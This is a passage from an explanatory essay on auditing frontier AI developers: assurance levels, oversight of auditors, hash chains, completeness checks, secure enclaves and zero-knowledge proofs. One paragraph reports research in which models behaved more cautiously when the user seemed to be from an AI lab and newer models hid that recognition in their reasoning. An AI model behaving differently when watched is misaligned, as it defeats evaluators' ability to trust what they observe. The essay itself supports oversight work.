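Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor. A company that publicly lied about having an audit could still face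 action under ordinary consumer protection law, but a company would keep its promise by hiring a weak auditor and truthfully announcing the hire.

The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. That could also affect compliance in Illinois, where the state's Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord probably wouldn't qualify now, because it doesn't require anything. If Congress or a federal agency made its audits compulsory, Illinois would have to decide whether they were equivalent to its own, given that the accord doesn't define independence.

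## Proposals for stronger checks: assurance levels and tamper-evident logs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that every audit report would state how much confidence it justifies. Two developers could both announce that they had passed an independent audit, even if one's auditor spent three weeks testing a single model and the other's spent a year examining the whole company.

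| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with the option of switching off safety classifiers; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about its training and practices | Any deliberate concealment |
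| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice; months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety arguments, staff in several teams | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | A long-running cover-up or a secret training run |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | Every model in full, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring or the chips |
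| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs throughout and short-notice inspections | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | A method of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit supports only a narrow conclusion. For example, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of AAL-1. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

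The higher levels cover the whole company because a true finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The chatbot company might have a well-filtered public chatbot and an unfiltered internal version that can send email and change code. It might also protect customers' accounts well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any filter.

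AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side has to plan for the other to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Governments might need that much certainty to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. The leaders might be defined as the companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

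The two recommended levels are much better at catching carelessness than fraud. An AAL-2 auditor who samples from the company's own list of models can't pick one that the company left off, just as the SOC 2 auditor's sample of tickets couldn't include the forgotten accounts. The labels could also confuse customers. A level describes how sure the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, and the company might still advertise itself as "AAL-3 audited".

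### Overseeing, renewing and paying for audits

Desai asks who will audit the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with governments approving its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access and check whether that auditor reached the same conclusion, much as Gujarat's back-checkers repeated the original readings. To make the body harder to capture, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and audit industries.

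As the case of BF Borgers showed, inspections achieve little unless the overseer acts quickly on what it finds.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage adds that such a body could attract AI specialists by paying more than governments do. He co-founded AVERI, a non-profit research institute, to promote frontier AI audits. Its donors include the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and several AI developers have offered it free use of their models. These ties justify some caution about its proposals, but AVERI discloses them, and no donor provides most of its funding.

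Brundage and colleagues also want each audit certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. If the chatbot company loosened its filter, customers could learn the same day that the certificate no longer applied. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happened, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

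Nobody has yet agreed on which changes are material. Developers alter their systems constantly, so a certificate that lapsed after every change would rarely be valid. But if it lapsed only when the company released a new model, it could remain in force after somebody switched off the filter.

Brundage and colleagues don't think a ban on contingent fees, like the one in Illinois, is enough to keep auditors independent. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works. Gujarat's central pool is some of the best evidence, though it was only one part of a larger package.

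Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that must pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one. Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026, when the White House accord's signatories are due to hire their own.

### Cost, expertise, speed and secrecy

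Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak objection for developers large enough to need an audit in Illinois, but a stronger one for startups. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some startups might abandon a product instead of paying for an audit.

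The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people know enough about both AI and governance, and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers. Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities.

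*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo has a more demanding standard. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A mixed team could meet that standard, but there may not be enough people for many such teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If demand grows faster than that workforce, auditors will be tempted to produce quick, superficial reports.

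AI systems also change so quickly that an audit can be out of date within days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access, having them work continuously, and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. But evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called a similar plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Developers could rotate the evaluators, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

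Auditors may also see unusually good behaviour from the models themselves. Krywko describes research by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user.

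Amodei's plan would let Anthropic redact legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety. That goes too far, since some details would help attackers, and METR considered all five of the redactions it examined in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report to be justified. Edwards makes a better point, predicting that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial.

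Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Their proposal is stronger than the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer itself edits the report.

Chiodo also argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR's experience supports him, because its most valuable findings came from asking questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

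### What a hash chain can detect

Auditors could take less on trust if companies' records were harder to falsify. Records can fail as evidence in four ways. Someone may alter them later (a failure of integrity), leave events out (completeness) or enter something false (accuracy). The records may also have little to do with the claim they are meant to support (relevance).

Cryptography is best at protecting integrity. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can find two different records that share one. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the code before it:

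hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Suppose the chatbot company logs how many conversations its classifier flags each day, and the first three counts are 12, 40 and 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H multiply the previous code by 31, add the new record and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from a code of 1.

| Entry | Original record | Code | Altered record | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 043 | 12 | 043 |
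| 2 | 40 | 373 | 4 | 337 |
| 3 | 9 | 572 | 9 | 456 |

If the company later changes the 40 to a 4, the code for entry 2 changes, and so does the code for entry 3, even though its record is the same. In a longer chain, every later code would change too. An outsider who wrote down 572 on the third day can recalculate the chain, get 456 and know that somebody has changed the log.

This toy function is easy to cheat, because the company could get back to 572 by also changing the third record from 9 to 125. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a standard function called SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same SHA-256 code.

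The method works only if an outsider has the last code. Otherwise the company can change the record, recalculate the chain and show the auditor a consistent log ending in 456. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges that the system's first release has this weakness. It also explains that an outsider should keep a count of the entries, because a log that somebody has cut short is still a valid chain. If the company sends out a code only once a month, it can rewrite anything it has logged since the last one.

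A hash chain can't show whether the original entries were true. If the company had logged 4 instead of 40 that day, the outsider would have written down 456 and every later check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if the classifier labelled a working password stealer "harmless" and the company digitally signed the label. *AuditWeave* (2026) explicitly assumes that companies record events honestly, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system does not try to guarantee completeness.

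### Finding events that nobody logged

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no analysis of a company's own log can show that nothing was left out. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. In one possible month, the agent sends three emails, all with approval. In another, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and hash codes, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. If she concludes that the evidence supports the claim, she will be wrong in the second case, so the only safe verdict is that she can't tell.

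The claim is easier to disprove than to support. One email that the agent certainly sent, but that is missing from a complete list of approvals, disproves it. To support it, the auditor needs a record that the firm's AI team doesn't control and that would reveal any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

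For a chatbot, users could hold the second record. The company could send a signed receipt for each conversation and let users check that the conversation appears in the log. If the company left out 200 harmful conversations and users checked a random 1% of all receipts, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one gap. But people who ask for help stealing passwords are unlikely to check their receipts. To address this, an auditor could plant conversations through ordinary accounts and check those receipts herself.

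An independent counter can find missing log entries that no user reports. In the chatbot example, the cloud provider might count 10 million conversations when the log had only 9 million. The company could account for the other million by logging a time and serial number for each business conversation whose text it can't store. The auditor should then match serial numbers, because the company could make the totals agree by inventing a million entries.

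Brundage and colleagues would do something similar with computing power, since training a secret model uses a lot of it. Suppose a data centre's operator confirms that a developer used 10,000 chips for all of a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the developer's logs accurately account for 6.9 million. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of the 10²⁶ at which the Illinois Act applies, so the developer couldn't have trained such a model in those hours. It could easily have used them to fine-tune an existing model to remove its safeguards, and an employee could carry the weights out on a USB stick without using any chip-hours.

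### Secure hardware

An auditor who receives a test score from a company may not know which model or program produced it. Secure hardware can help by running the software in an enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how an outsider can check what software an enclave is running, a process called attestation. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. The outsider compares these hashes with those of software she has inspected, and sends her data only if they match. She still has to trust the manufacturer to protect the secret and not to collude with the cloud provider.

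*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs a safety test in an enclave and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. If the company also runs its public service in an enclave, users can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. This would address a weakness of AIUC-1 certificates, because customers could tell if a supplier had replaced the model between tests.

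The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and required trust in Amazon, which supplied the hardware. Its enclaves couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models, so it produced about 2 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the cost multiple to as little as five.

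Newer hardware has done better. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on one GPU, and found that secure mode reduced the work the GPU could do under heavy use by 11.5% to 20.2%. The largest models need many GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested eight in a single machine, but it measured only performance and assumed the security worked.

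In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first use of an enclave to test a company's proprietary model with another organisation's secret questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before. A separate test used secret prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. The enclave was meant to hide the questions from Google, which could otherwise train a model on them, and to hide Google's model weights from the evaluators. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and five rows of test data.

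The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. Google supplied the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. Keeping the questions secret from Google therefore depended partly on Google itself. The paper reports no test scores, so it is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

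### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also prove a test result mathematically, without relying on a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of someone who proves that her income is below $30,000, and so qualifies for a benefit, without revealing how much she earns.

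For an AI model, the company first publishes a commitment to its weights. This works like a sealed envelope, since outsiders can't see the weights and the company can't swap them later. Let θ be the weights, r a random number that helps hide them, and c the commitment. For a public test S and a score v, the company proves that it knows a θ and an r for which:

c = Commit(θ, r) and score(θ, S) = v

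According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), such a proof shows an auditor that, except with negligible probability, the company hasn't used different weights, changed the declared design of the model or claimed a score that the weights don't achieve. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs still require a great deal of computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists prototypes for language models, including zkLLM and zkGPT, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Brundage and colleagues think the proofs must become more efficient before companies can use them at scale.

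A valid proof may also be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn a certificate for over 99% accuracy on a known test and score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper proposes using test data that is independent of the model and its training. In practice, the company should commit to its weights before it sees the questions, and the auditor should use new questions each time.

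### Which failures each technique can catch

| Technique | Integrity | Completeness | Accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with an outsider holding the last code | Yes, up to that code | No | No | No |
| Matching the log to receipts or an outside counter | Partly | Yes, for events in the second record | Only for facts in both records | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, for the model, program and data it ran | No | Confirms that the program produced the score | No |
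| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the committed model | No | Confirms the model's score on that test | No |
| Outsiders relabelling a random sample | No | No | Yes, within sampling error | Only if outsiders also choose the definitions |

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent selective reporting by themselves, because a company could still publish only its favourable results, all of them genuine. An auditor can prevent this by controlling which questions are asked, or by requiring the company to enter every test in a public register before running it.

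The cryptographic techniques can't make a measurement relevant. If the chatbot company had calculated its misuse rate in an enclave, outsiders could be certain of the arithmetic, but the rate would still leave out most of the conversations in which the chatbot helped someone steal passwords.
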